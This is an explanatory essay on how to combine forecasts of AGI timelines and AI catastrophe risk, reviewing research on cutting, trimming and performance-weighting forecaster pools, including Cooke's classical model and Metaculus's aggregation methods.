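The 2022 tournament provides the only direct evidence on how short-run accuracy relates to views on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quartiles by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the short run but differed widely on the risk of extinction, so short-run accuracy can't be used to decide which group to believe. Giving more weight to the accurate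 participants also wouldn't shift the risk estimates in any consistent direction.

This result concerns what accurate people believe about the long run, but there is little data on whether those beliefs are right. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked for public forecasting records and found very few with horizons of more than a year, let alone more than ten. Most of the longer-range records it found covered one to ten years, mainly at the shorter end.

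A simple model can estimate how much of a forecaster's short-run lead should carry over to the long run. Let R be the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real skill rather than luck, and let ρ be the correlation between real short-run skill and long-run skill. If a forecaster's measured score is one standard deviation better than average, their expected long-run skill is ρ√R standard deviations above average. If we guess that R is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4, the expected long-run lead is 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.28 standard deviations.

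With these guesses, the largest gap between groups of tournament participants shrinks from 0.18 standard deviations to 0.05, which is small enough to ignore. The gap between the public and the median participant shrinks from 1.82 to about 0.5, which still justifies giving the public less weight. The exact values don't matter much, because a small gap stays negligible under any plausible choice and the large one disappears only if ρ is nearly zero.

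Errors in time are also hard to carry over from short-run to long-run forecasts. Developments that company leaders predicted within six months took six to 18 months, so they arrived up to a year late, or took up to three times as long as predicted. If a leader said in late 2026 that AGI would arrive in four years, adding a delay of up to a year gives 2030 to 2031, while multiplying by a factor of up to three gives 2030 to 2038. The short-run record fits both corrections equally well.

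Forecasting skill may also depend on the subject. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on AI earned them mainly on technical questions. His main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly didn't. Extending trend lines works for computing power, but nobody has an equivalent method for elections or treaties.

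If Nardo is right, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities should count for more in a timeline estimate than in an estimate of catastrophe. The date of a technical milestone depends largely on trends like those the forecaster got right. The chance of catastrophe also depends on how governments and companies respond and on whether safety methods work, and the same forecaster may be no better than average at predicting those. An aggregator can therefore give a source different weights in the two estimates. In a linear pool, though, each source's weight should be the same for every date on a timeline, to avoid the impossible curves described earlier.

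When judging forecasters by their past scores, the type of question may matter as much as the subject. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how this success declines on other kinds. One example is conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Most policy questions about AI risk are conditional. An aggregator who adds an AI forecaster to the pool because of its excellent scores has the same problem as one who added superforecasters in 2022, because the scores come from questions unlike the ones now being asked.

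More evidence will arrive in 2030, when the next set of tournament questions resolves. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. Their Brier scores on the question will be nearly identical if he doesn't (0.0001 and 0.008) and poor if he does (0.98 and 0.83).

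## Cutting the pool to its better members

An aggregator can cut the pool by ranking the sources on a signal of quality, choosing how many of the top ones to keep, and averaging those with equal weights. This requires only a rough ranking, whereas the best weights from the pooling formulas require an estimate of each source's variance and bias.

An aggregator who cuts more sources has to trust the ranking more. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a 2012 working paper, Mannes, Soll and Larrick asked people about a committee of five that forecasts attendance at film screenings. The best member misses by 10 people on average, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. Of 96 respondents, 67 thought the average of all five forecasts would miss by 30. If the errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, it misses by about 15. The table gives the same calculation for smaller groups. The last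 column assumes that the aggregator's ranking is no better than random.

| Members kept | Average miss if the ranking is right | Average miss if the ranking is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 11 | 23 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 |
| All 5 | 15 | 15 |

Suppose the ranking is either right or worthless. Keeping only the top member then beats keeping everyone if the aggregator is at least 76% sure the ranking is right. For keeping the top three, the threshold is about 63%.

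### Ranking by past accuracy

Mannes and colleagues tried this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things like temperatures, distances and prices, made by nearly 1,400 people, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. For each new question, they ranked the judges by accuracy, either in the previous round or over the whole record, and averaged the estimates of the top two, the top three and so on up to ten. The table shows each method's error divided by the average judge's error.

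| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Top judge in the previous round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Top judge over the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd, ranked by the previous round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, ranked by the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The small crowds, averaged over all sizes from two to ten, were clearly better than the top judge. Last period's winner often owes a lot to luck. For example, the economist Sung Won Sohn had the most accurate forecasts on a Wall Street Journal panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005, but in the next half-year he came 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

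The small crowds' gains over the average of everyone were much smaller. Only one of the four comparisons shows a statistically significant gain, a reduction in error of about 6% for economists ranked by the previous round. Most of the improvement came from averaging itself, and most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. In a classroom exercise by Jack Soll, one of the three researchers, people guess the value of the nickels that would fill a water bottle. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, one person misses by $45 on average, two people by $35 and three by $30. Leaving out the thirtieth person would therefore barely change the error.

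The published 2014 version of the study covered 90 datasets and found that groups of five did well in a wide range of settings. Much smaller groups are risky. In another experiment by Mannes and colleagues, 80 students forecast interest rates by choosing among 11 economists, with a bonus for accuracy. When students could pick any number of economists, they most often chose two. But always using the previous round's top two gave an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for all 11, 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for a group of six. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11.

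Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested the method on a much larger crowd. In fantasy football, each "manager" picks real players for an imaginary team and each week names a captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 managers by a formula based on how long they had played and how well they had done in earlier seasons. Then they let the top managers vote on a captain for each week of the 2012/13 season. The captains chosen by the whole crowd earned about 280 points. Every top group of 10,000 or fewer earned more than 300, although 93% of the top 10,000 managers earned less than that with their own choices. The formula explained only about a fifth of the variation in managers' scores, so a weak signal was enough to find a better crowd when there were so many people to rank. Giving extra votes to the best-ranked managers added little.

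They also derived a rule for adding a member to a group that votes between two options. The new member helps if their edge over a coin flip is at least about half of the group's average edge. If the members are right 70% of the time on average, adding someone who is right 60% of the time improves the vote, but adding someone who is right 59% of the time makes it worse. Similarly, in the earlier result for averages, a source noticeably worse than the others can still deserve full weight.

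### Ranking by what each person adds

A person's own accuracy isn't always the best guide to whether to keep them in the pool. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measured each judge's contribution, meaning how much better the crowd's average forecast scores with that judge than without. They used 104 yes-or-no questions about current events from a public forecasting website. Of the site's 1,233 volunteers, 420 had answered at least ten questions, and 220 of those had a positive contribution. The results, converted to Brier scores, were as follows.

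| Pool | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All 1,233 volunteers, equal weights | 0.164 |
| The 420 who answered at least ten questions, equal weights | 0.163 |
| The 220 positive contributors, equal weights | 0.135 |
| The 220 positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| The 220 with the best scores of their own, weighted by those scores | 0.199 |

Cutting the pool by activity alone changed almost nothing. Cutting by contribution improved the score by 17%, while selecting and weighting people by their own scores gave a worse result than making no cut. Most judges did well or badly on the same questions, so their own scores distinguish them poorly. Volunteers also chose which questions to forecast, so some of the good scores may have come from easy questions.

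Budescu and Chen calculated contributions from every question except the one they were testing, including later ones. A real aggregator wouldn't have the results of later questions, so they repeated the test on 90 new questions, recalculating contributions each time a question resolved. The contribution-weighted pool beat the plain average of active volunteers on 71 of the 90.

They then applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For inflation, the equally weighted pool was most accurate with the six best contributors, and with fewer than three it was worse than the whole panel. For economic growth, no cut helped enough. Both the whole panel and the positive contributors scored worse than a forecast that gave every possible range of growth the same probability.

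Only 27% of these professional forecasters made positive contributions on both inflation and growth, and 41% did so on one but not the other, even though the two are closely related measures of the same economy. An aggregator who selects people by their accuracy on AI benchmarks and then uses the group to estimate the risk of catastrophe assumes that skill carries over between subjects that are much less closely related.

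### How superforecasters were chosen

The best-known cut in forecasting is the Good Judgment Project's selection of superforecasters. The project won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. After the first year, it put the top 2% of its forecasters into separate teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that these teams did significantly better than every other group.

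Most superforecasters didn't fall back to average, though many would have if they had just been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they were highly accurate two years in a row. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* mentions some decline, with about 70% of them keeping their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected from pure luck.

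The record doesn't show how much of the advantage came from cutting the pool. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the project's win to training people to avoid biases, having them work in teams and markets, moving the best forecasters into elite teams, and tuning the aggregation formula. Members of the elite teams also shared more news and asked their teammates more questions than other forecasters did. An aggregator who collects the published forecasts of five people with good records gets the benefit of selection, but not of teamwork.

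The selection also tested skill only on the tournament's own kind of question, and in Todd's comparison that skill didn't carry over to AI.

### Ranking people who have no record

Most people who publish AI timelines have too few resolved forecasts for any of these rankings. Goldstein and colleagues had the same problem and dropped the 38,365 of their 100,000 managers who were new to the game. That was practical with so many managers, but it would remove most of an AI pool, and the lack of a record doesn't show that a source is bad.

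Credentials, the obvious substitute, predicted little in Budescu and Chen's data. Volunteers' self-reported education, forecasting experience, knowledge of the subject and time spent reading news all had low correlations with their contributions. Mannes and colleagues note that people often mistake confidence or talkativeness for expertise. They conclude from earlier research that people can usually recognise the better members of a group, but not the best one, which is another reason to keep several people instead of one.

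An aggregator can also look at how people explain their forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to check 55,463 written explanations from the Good Judgment Project for sixty patterns, such as reasoning from statistics on similar past events, extreme confidence, or a mismatch between the explanation and the probability. A regression combined the sixty results into one quality score for each explanation. The scores correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season.

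They then used the scores to cut the pool for each question, keeping the top twenty or top ten of the first thirty forecasts according to one of several signals. The clearest gains came from ranking the forecasters, either by their accuracy in the previous season or by the average quality of their explanations. Ranking the forecasts by the quality of their explanations did little to improve the pool, even though explanation quality was the best predictor of which single forecasts were accurate. The median of all thirty was also harder to improve on than the mean, because bad forecasts already have little effect on a median.

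The averages for explanation quality included explanations that forecasters wrote later in the same season. An aggregator working in real time wouldn't have those, so the reported gain may be somewhat too large. The ranking by the previous season's accuracy doesn't have this problem.

Aggregators of AI estimates usually have one essay or interview per person, which is the situation in which the cut helped least. A single explanation is more useful for finding bad forecasts than good ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasts into nine groups by explanation quality, the worst group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd median's at the time. The gap was only 0.04 for the third-worst group, and accuracy improved little from there upwards. It's therefore reasonable to drop a source whose explanation contradicts its number, but not to keep only the three best-argued essays.

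People also find it hard to judge the quality of an essay. During the tournament, other forecasters rated some of the explanations, and their ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the language model's scores on the same explanations. The human ratings mostly followed length, which had almost no relationship with accuracy. Someone reading about AI risk may similarly give too much credit to a long report.

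Another method scores forecasters by comparing their answers with one another while the questions are still open. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) tested five such scores on 14 datasets. About half of the forecasters in the top 30% on one score were in the top 30% on all five. Of those who were in the top 30% on all five, 60% were among the most accurate 30% of forecasters, twice the share expected from a random choice. The researchers report that averaging the selected forecasters improved accuracy. For AI timelines, however, if most forecasters underestimate the pace of progress in the same way, a score based on their answers could rank the few who are right near the bottom.

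### Trimming by position

Trimming removes the highest and lowest estimates, so it needs no information about the sources. A related method, Winsorizing, replaces each extreme estimate with the nearest remaining one. According to *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026), Jose and Winkler found in 2008 that both methods beat the simple average, particularly when the forecasts varied a lot. One reason may be that weak forecasters sometimes make bolder forecasts, as Budescu and Chen note of stock market analysts.

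Trimming both ends equally isn't neutral for small probabilities. Suppose five sources put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%.

| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Average of all five | 15.2% |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 5.3% |
| Winsorized average | 5.4% |
| Median | 5% |

Removing the highest estimate, 60%, and the lowest, 0.1%, cuts the combined risk estimate by about two-thirds, although trimming seems to treat both sides alike. This is an improvement if the 60% came from someone who misread the question, but if it came from the best-informed source, the aggregator has discarded the most important number without examining it. Trimming would remove an accurate outlier like the *AI 2027* scenario in the same way.

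When the sources give whole distributions, trimming can also make the pool narrower or wider. Jose and colleagues propose two versions in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*. Exterior trimming removes the distributions with the highest and lowest averages, which helps when a diverse crowd makes the linear pool too wide. Interior trimming removes those with averages in the middle, which helps when forecasters are overconfident and agree too much. For example, if five sources give bell curves centred on 2028, 2032, 2036, 2040 and 2044, each with a standard deviation of 3 years, the linear pool has a standard deviation of 6.4 years. Removing the two outer sources lowers it to 4.4, and removing only the middle one raises it to 7.0. The pool stays centred on 2036 in all three cases.

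In surveys of professional forecasters in the US and Europe, trimmed pools could outperform the linear pool. But choosing between the two versions of trimming requires knowing whether the pool is too wide or too narrow, which nobody can check yet for AGI. In Darden's *Too many expert opinions in the bunch*, one of the researchers also advises starting with a sizable crowd. With five published timelines, removing one from each end discards 40% of the pool.

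### Minimum size for markets and questions

An aggregator using prediction markets or forecasting platforms can also ignore any question with too few traders or forecasters. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis of the site's resolved yes-or-no markets, excluded those that had lasted less than seven days or attracted fewer than three traders. Even these mild conditions removed about a third of all markets.

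The analysis measures accuracy with a skill score,

skill = 1 − Brier score / (r × (1 − r))

where r is the share of markets in the group that resolved "yes". A skill of zero is what someone would get by always forecasting r, and a perfect forecaster would get one. Markets with very little trading had a skill close to zero. Accuracy improved with volume up to about 10,000 units of play money, with most of the gain in the first 1,000, and above 10,000 it stayed the same or got worse. If this pattern is real, a low minimum is more sensible than weights that keep growing with volume.

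A market's skill also depends on its age and how far away its resolution is. Three days after opening, markets that would resolve a year later gave almost no information beyond the base rate. The table shows the skill of markets on some relevant topics.

| Topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
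| AI | 4,215 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

A market on whether AGI will arrive by 2035 is much closer to the third column than to the last one, no matter how many people trade on it. We can't tell from the figures whether old markets are better because traders have had time to think or because the markets are close to resolving, so a minimum age might not help.

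A commenter pointed out that the filters introduced an error, because they rely on how many traders a market eventually attracts and how soon it resolves, which nobody knows on the third day. Suppose 100 markets each ask whether something will happen within a month, and each has a 40% chance and a price of 40 cents. Forty events happen, ten of them in the first week. The seven-day filter drops those ten markets, which leaves 30 events in 90 markets, or 33%. The prices were right, but they now look seven percentage points too high. The analysis found that early prices were about eight points too high, and some of that may come from the filter. The author accepted the criticism and decided to turn the post back into a draft.

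Someone combining forecasts today can still exclude a market that has only two traders, because the current number is known. But a test of whether such a rule improves accuracy has to use only what was known when each forecast was made.

### Whether to admit AI forecasters

Some aggregators may want to exclude AI forecasting systems on principle, and in 2024 there was also a fair argument for doing so based on accuracy. However, the system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) did slightly better than the human crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure, giving a probability between 30% and 70%, with a Brier score of 0.238 against the crowd's 0.240. The researchers also tried averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, an alternative to excluding it.

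By July 2026 that argument had become much weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark. The p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.41 for the Cassi system and about 0.15 for the others. On questions from prediction platforms, the Cassi system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The main weakness of the comparison is that the Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. A new round was due in fall 2026.

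An aggregator who includes superforecasters because of their record on short-run questions can't consistently exclude an AI system with an equal record just because it isn't human. The earlier doubts about whether short-run skill carries over to forecasting AGI or catastrophe apply to both.

Overlap is the better reason for caution. Many systems rely on the same few language models and are likely to share those models' errors, so ten of them shouldn't count as ten independent forecasts. The benchmark's tournament also lets entrants use tools and extra information, so some systems may look up the current crowd forecast and partly repeat a platform that is already in the pool.

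Aggregators also need to check whether a platform's published median counts automated accounts. If it does, adding an AI system as a separate source may count that system twice, and if it doesn't, the platform has already excluded those accounts. Automated accounts can have a large effect on questions with few forecasters. If ten similar AI systems joined the 17 people who forecast world GDP per person after AGI on Metaculus, they would make up 37% of the forecasters, and an error they shared could move the median considerably.

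### Where to draw the line

Any cut-off can keep one source and drop another that is almost as good. Suppose an aggregator ranks six forecasters and keeps the top five, whose dates for AGI are 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033 and 2045. Their average is between 2033 and 2034. If the fifth-ranked forecaster, who says 2045, had swapped places with the sixth, who says 2031, the average would be between 2030 and 2031, almost three years earlier. So few AI questions have resolved that the order of those two could easily be luck. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, warn that choosing the best group depends on estimates of each judge's ability, and that weights based on poor estimates can do worse than a simple average.

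The number of members to keep is also partly arbitrary. In the data of Mannes and colleagues, beating the average of everyone took only three economists when they were ranked by the previous round, but laboratory estimates ranked by the whole record needed a group of seven. The European inflation pool was most accurate with six. Roger Cooke's method for expert panels, a form of performance weighting, sets its cut-off by accuracy on test questions instead of by the number of experts. The exact size often matters little. In the European inflation data, when forecasts were weighted by contribution, a group of three to six was less than 2.5% better than all of the roughly 36 positive contributors. An aggregator can calculate the result for every size from three upwards and report the range. If the result depends on whether the pool has five members or six, the ranking isn't good enough to justify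 a cut.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, warns that including inaccurate methods makes a combination worse. *Forecasting* (2020), another review, cites an earlier conclusion by Mannes and colleagues that averaging helps even when people differ greatly in accuracy, because their errors differ too. Both can be true, but most rules for cutting a pool consider only accuracy, which makes diversity harder to protect. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) criticises this and argues for considering robustness and diversity as well.

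Keeping only the most accurate forecasters can remove people who improve the combined forecast. In the European inflation survey, 15 of the 76 regular forecasters scored worse than a forecast that spreads probability evenly, yet on average they improved the panel's forecast. They tended to be right when the others were wrong. A ranking by individual accuracy would typically have put them in the middle, behind the 22 forecasters who beat the even forecast, so keeping only the best few would have dropped them.

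Soll says his method is meant for choosing among 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people. An aggregator of AI timelines usually has five to ten published estimates, so keeping the best five may hardly change the pool, and keeping the best two is risky. The method fits better within a single source that has many forecasters. LEAP surveyed 277 experts in its second wave, and some of their forecasts about AI have since resolved. The Institute could rank the experts by how much each adds to the panel's accuracy on those questions, and publish the top third's AGI median next to the full panel's. Outsiders would need the individual forecasts to do this.

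## Keeping every source and weighting by performance

An aggregator can keep every source and weight each by its track record, which avoids having to draw a line between the fifth-ranked source and the sixth. The best-tested way to do this is Roger Cooke's classical model. It also gives no weight to experts who score below a cut-off, but analysts can remove the cut-off to see how much weighting and exclusion each contribute.

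### How the classical model computes a weight

The experts on a panel estimate the quantities the study is about, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. They also answer calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the aggregator knows or soon will but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

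These values divide the scale into four bands. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert will find 5% of the answers in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest. If the actual shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄, the mismatch is

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

where an empty band adds zero. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. This is a p-value, and the method takes it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

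A vague expert can be perfectly calibrated, so the method also scores information, meaning how concentrated the expert's distributions are. The baseline is an even spread of probability over a range slightly wider than needed to cover all the experts' values and the true answer. An expert who matches that baseline scores zero, and halving the width of every distribution adds roughly 0.7. Each expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information, and the combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, called a linear pool.

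Here is how that works for three invented experts who have each answered ten calibration questions.

| Expert | Answers in the four bands | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 52% |
| Gil | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 48% |
| Hana | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.6% |

Hana's ranges are the narrowest, but six of the ten correct answers fell outside them, when she should have expected about one. Her high information score can't make up for that. Gil is somewhat overconfident, but he gets almost as much weight as Fay because his ranges are narrower.

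The last step is to choose a cut-off for statistical accuracy. For each candidate threshold, the method drops every expert who falls below it, pools the rest, and scores the pool on the calibration questions as if it were one more expert. It keeps the threshold that gives the pool the highest product of statistical accuracy and information.

Hana's case suggests that the method nearly excludes bad experts even without a cut-off. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. The best expert's statistical accuracy was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. The cut-off therefore matters mostly for decent experts like Gil. In 14 of the 33 studies, the pool with the cut-off has exactly the same scores as the single best expert, which suggests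 the cut-off removed everyone else.

### Weighting with and without the cut-off

Colson and Cooke scored several ways of combining each panel's estimates, using the same questions used to set the weights. The table shows the typical ratio of each method's combined score (accuracy times information) to that of equal weights. The figure for weights without a cut-off is the geometric mean of the ratios from Colson and Cooke's scores for each study.

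| Method | Score relative to equal weights |
|---|---|
| Single best expert | 1.8 |
| Performance weights, no cut-off | 1.7 |
| Performance weights, optimised cut-off | 3.4 |
| The same, with separate weights for each question | 3.9 |

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies with the cut-off, but without it they did worse in six. Exclusion therefore seems to add about as much as weighting does.

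But the comparison is biased towards the cut-off. The method can choose a threshold of zero, which keeps everyone, so on these questions the optimised version can never do worse than the version without a cut-off. Testing whether exclusion helps requires new questions, and Colson and Cooke ran their out-of-sample test only on the version with the cut-off. Their results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the benefit on new questions comes from dropping people.

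### What happens on new questions

The answers to a panel's main questions often arrive decades later or never, so researchers test performance weighting by splitting the calibration questions. Colson and Cooke computed the weights from 80% of each study's questions, scored the pool on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001.

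The typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. Performance weights scored only about three-quarters as high as equal weights on statistical accuracy but about twice as high on information, which gave them the higher combined score (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). Performance weighting therefore made the pooled distributions narrower and somewhat less well calibrated, which counts as a net improvement under the combined score. An aggregator who worries more about overconfidence than vagueness in AI estimates could reasonably prefer equal weights.

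Results for single panels varied a lot. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights scored 0.61 against 0.36 for equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 44% of the equal-weights score on new questions. In the ice sheets panel, whose subject also plays out over a long time, performance weights scored 0.62 against 0.25 on the questions used to set the weights, but 12% below equal weights on new questions.

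The number of calibration questions didn't predict how well weighting worked out of sample, at least within the narrow range that these studies used. The skill of the best expert did predict it, with a correlation of 0.50, because weighting can only help much if someone in the panel deserves a high weight. The typical advantage from weighting was a factor of 1.54 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05, and 1.14 when it was below.

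### The critics and the reply

Robert Clemen asked in 2008 whether the classical model worked on questions that hadn't been used to set its weights. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights from the others and scored the pooled estimate on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they increased the number to 40.

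Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have performed equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads 50%. If the tester removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses are five heads and four tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The tester then scores the pool on the removed tail, to which it gives only a 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% chance. The same happens in reverse when the tester removes a head, so the weighted pool does worse than a 50% forecast on every toss.

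The objection is sound, because removing an answer always biases the remaining evidence against it. But it doesn't show how large the bias was in real studies, and Cooke is defending a method he invented. Better evidence comes from tests that hold back more than one question. Cooke split 13 panels with at least 16 questions into halves, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of them. After removing the overlap with their own data, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better in 54 of 73 studies.

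The dispute may also be smaller than it sounds. Budescu and Chen favour a rival method, but they summarise Clemen's work and Lin and Cheng's work as showing that performance weights generally did better than equal weights.

*Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Its baseline combined the experts' medians with equal weights, as many aggregators of AI timelines do. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median was 46% better than this baseline, and doing so with performance weights was 65% better. So about 70% of the improvement came from using whole distributions, which an aggregator can do without scoring anyone.

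They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. If so, randomly swapping each question's answers among members of the same panel should produce about as much variation in scores as the original panels had. They rejected that hypothesis at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion, so experts do differ in skill on questions from their own field. The test doesn't settle whether ten questions are enough to measure the difference.

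### Shrinking the weights

Ten other calibration questions would give the same experts different weights. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, tried to correct for this by pulling each weight towards the average weight:

new weight = M × old weight + (1 − M) × average weight, where M = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

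Here σ² measures how much this expert's weight varies between sets of questions, and τ² measures how much the experts' true weights differ. A weight that is mostly noise moves most of the way to the average. For example, if M is one half for everyone, weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. If M is zero for everyone, the weights are equal.

Keeping every source and weighting by performance should in theory improve the pool, but Dharmarathne and colleagues' test of this was inconclusive. They could find only two suitable data sets with enough questions, 35 in one and 31 in the other. They used ten questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pool.

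| Data set | Accuracy, normal weights | Accuracy, shrunken weights | Information, normal weights | Information, shrunken weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 questions | 0.750 | 0.759 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 31 questions | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The accuracy scores in the first pair are practically identical. In the second data set, both pools were badly calibrated, and shrinking made the calibration slightly worse.

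They had more success with the problem that analysts often have to discard a few badly worded calibration questions. Across 49 studies, shrunken weights based on seven questions performed about as well as normal weights based on the full set, usually ten. But to estimate how much the weights vary, the researchers repeatedly drew seven questions from the full set, which an aggregator with only seven couldn't do.

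### Weighting by contribution

The classical model scores each expert alone. Budescu and Chen's contribution weights depend on how much each person improves the crowd, which the last section used as a way of cutting the pool. The method also produces weights. For each judge, it calculates

contribution = average, over the questions the judge answered, of (crowd's Brier score without the judge − crowd's Brier score with the judge)

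Suppose that three judges give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 20%, and it happens. Their average is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Leaving out the first judge would raise the score to 0.30, leaving out the second would raise it to 0.36, and leaving out the third would lower it to 0.12. Each judge's contribution is the change in the score when they are left out, so the contributions are about 0.05, 0.11 and −0.13. The method drops the third judge and weights the other two in proportion to their contributions, at 32% and 68%. In practice, one question is far too few to set the weights.

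They scored the crowd after dropping the negative contributors and again after weighting the rest. Dropping people produced about 60% of the 28% improvement on current events, and weighting produced the other 40%. On European inflation, dropping people produced almost 80% of the gain.

Weighting also made the average less accurate than a plain one when the pool held fewer than 16 of the top inflation forecasters. The best plain average, which used six people, was about 2.5% better than the weighted average. When all the forecasters are good, the remaining differences in their measured contributions are probably mostly noise.

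The results also depended on the subject and the scoring rule. When Budescu and Chen updated the weights as new events resolved, the method improved forecasts of political events by 53% but made economic ones 10% worse. With the logarithmic score, the overall improvement shrank from 28% to about 7%.

### The two Metaculus predictions

For years Metaculus published two combined forecasts for the same questions. The Community Prediction, which it still shows, weights forecasts by how recent they are, not by the forecaster's skill. Metaculus numbers each person's latest forecast from oldest to newest, gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, and takes the weighted median. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten forecasts have about 43% of the weight. The number of people who must update to change the result substantially is roughly the square root of the number of forecasters. On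 the AGI question, with about 1,900 forecasters, that is around 44 people.

The Metaculus Prediction also gave more weight to users with better records. Its model adjusted each user's forecasts for calibration and pushed the result away from 50%. Its forecasts were slightly more accurate by Brier score.

| Questions | Performance-weighted Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|
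| Resolved in 2021, reported by Metaculus | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| All questions, reported in *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* | 0.122 | 0.127 |

Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and its account of the two forecasts doesn't explain why. A gain of 1% to 4% may not have justified a second number that users couldn't check. Some of the gain probably came from pushing forecasts away from 50%, so the part due to skill weights may be smaller.

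The gap can be larger in some categories, including artificial intelligence, according to *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*. AI forecasts also have more room for improvement. *Metaculus Predictions Are Much Better Than Low Information* reports that the Community Prediction's Brier score was 0.210 on AI questions and 0.127 on all questions. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

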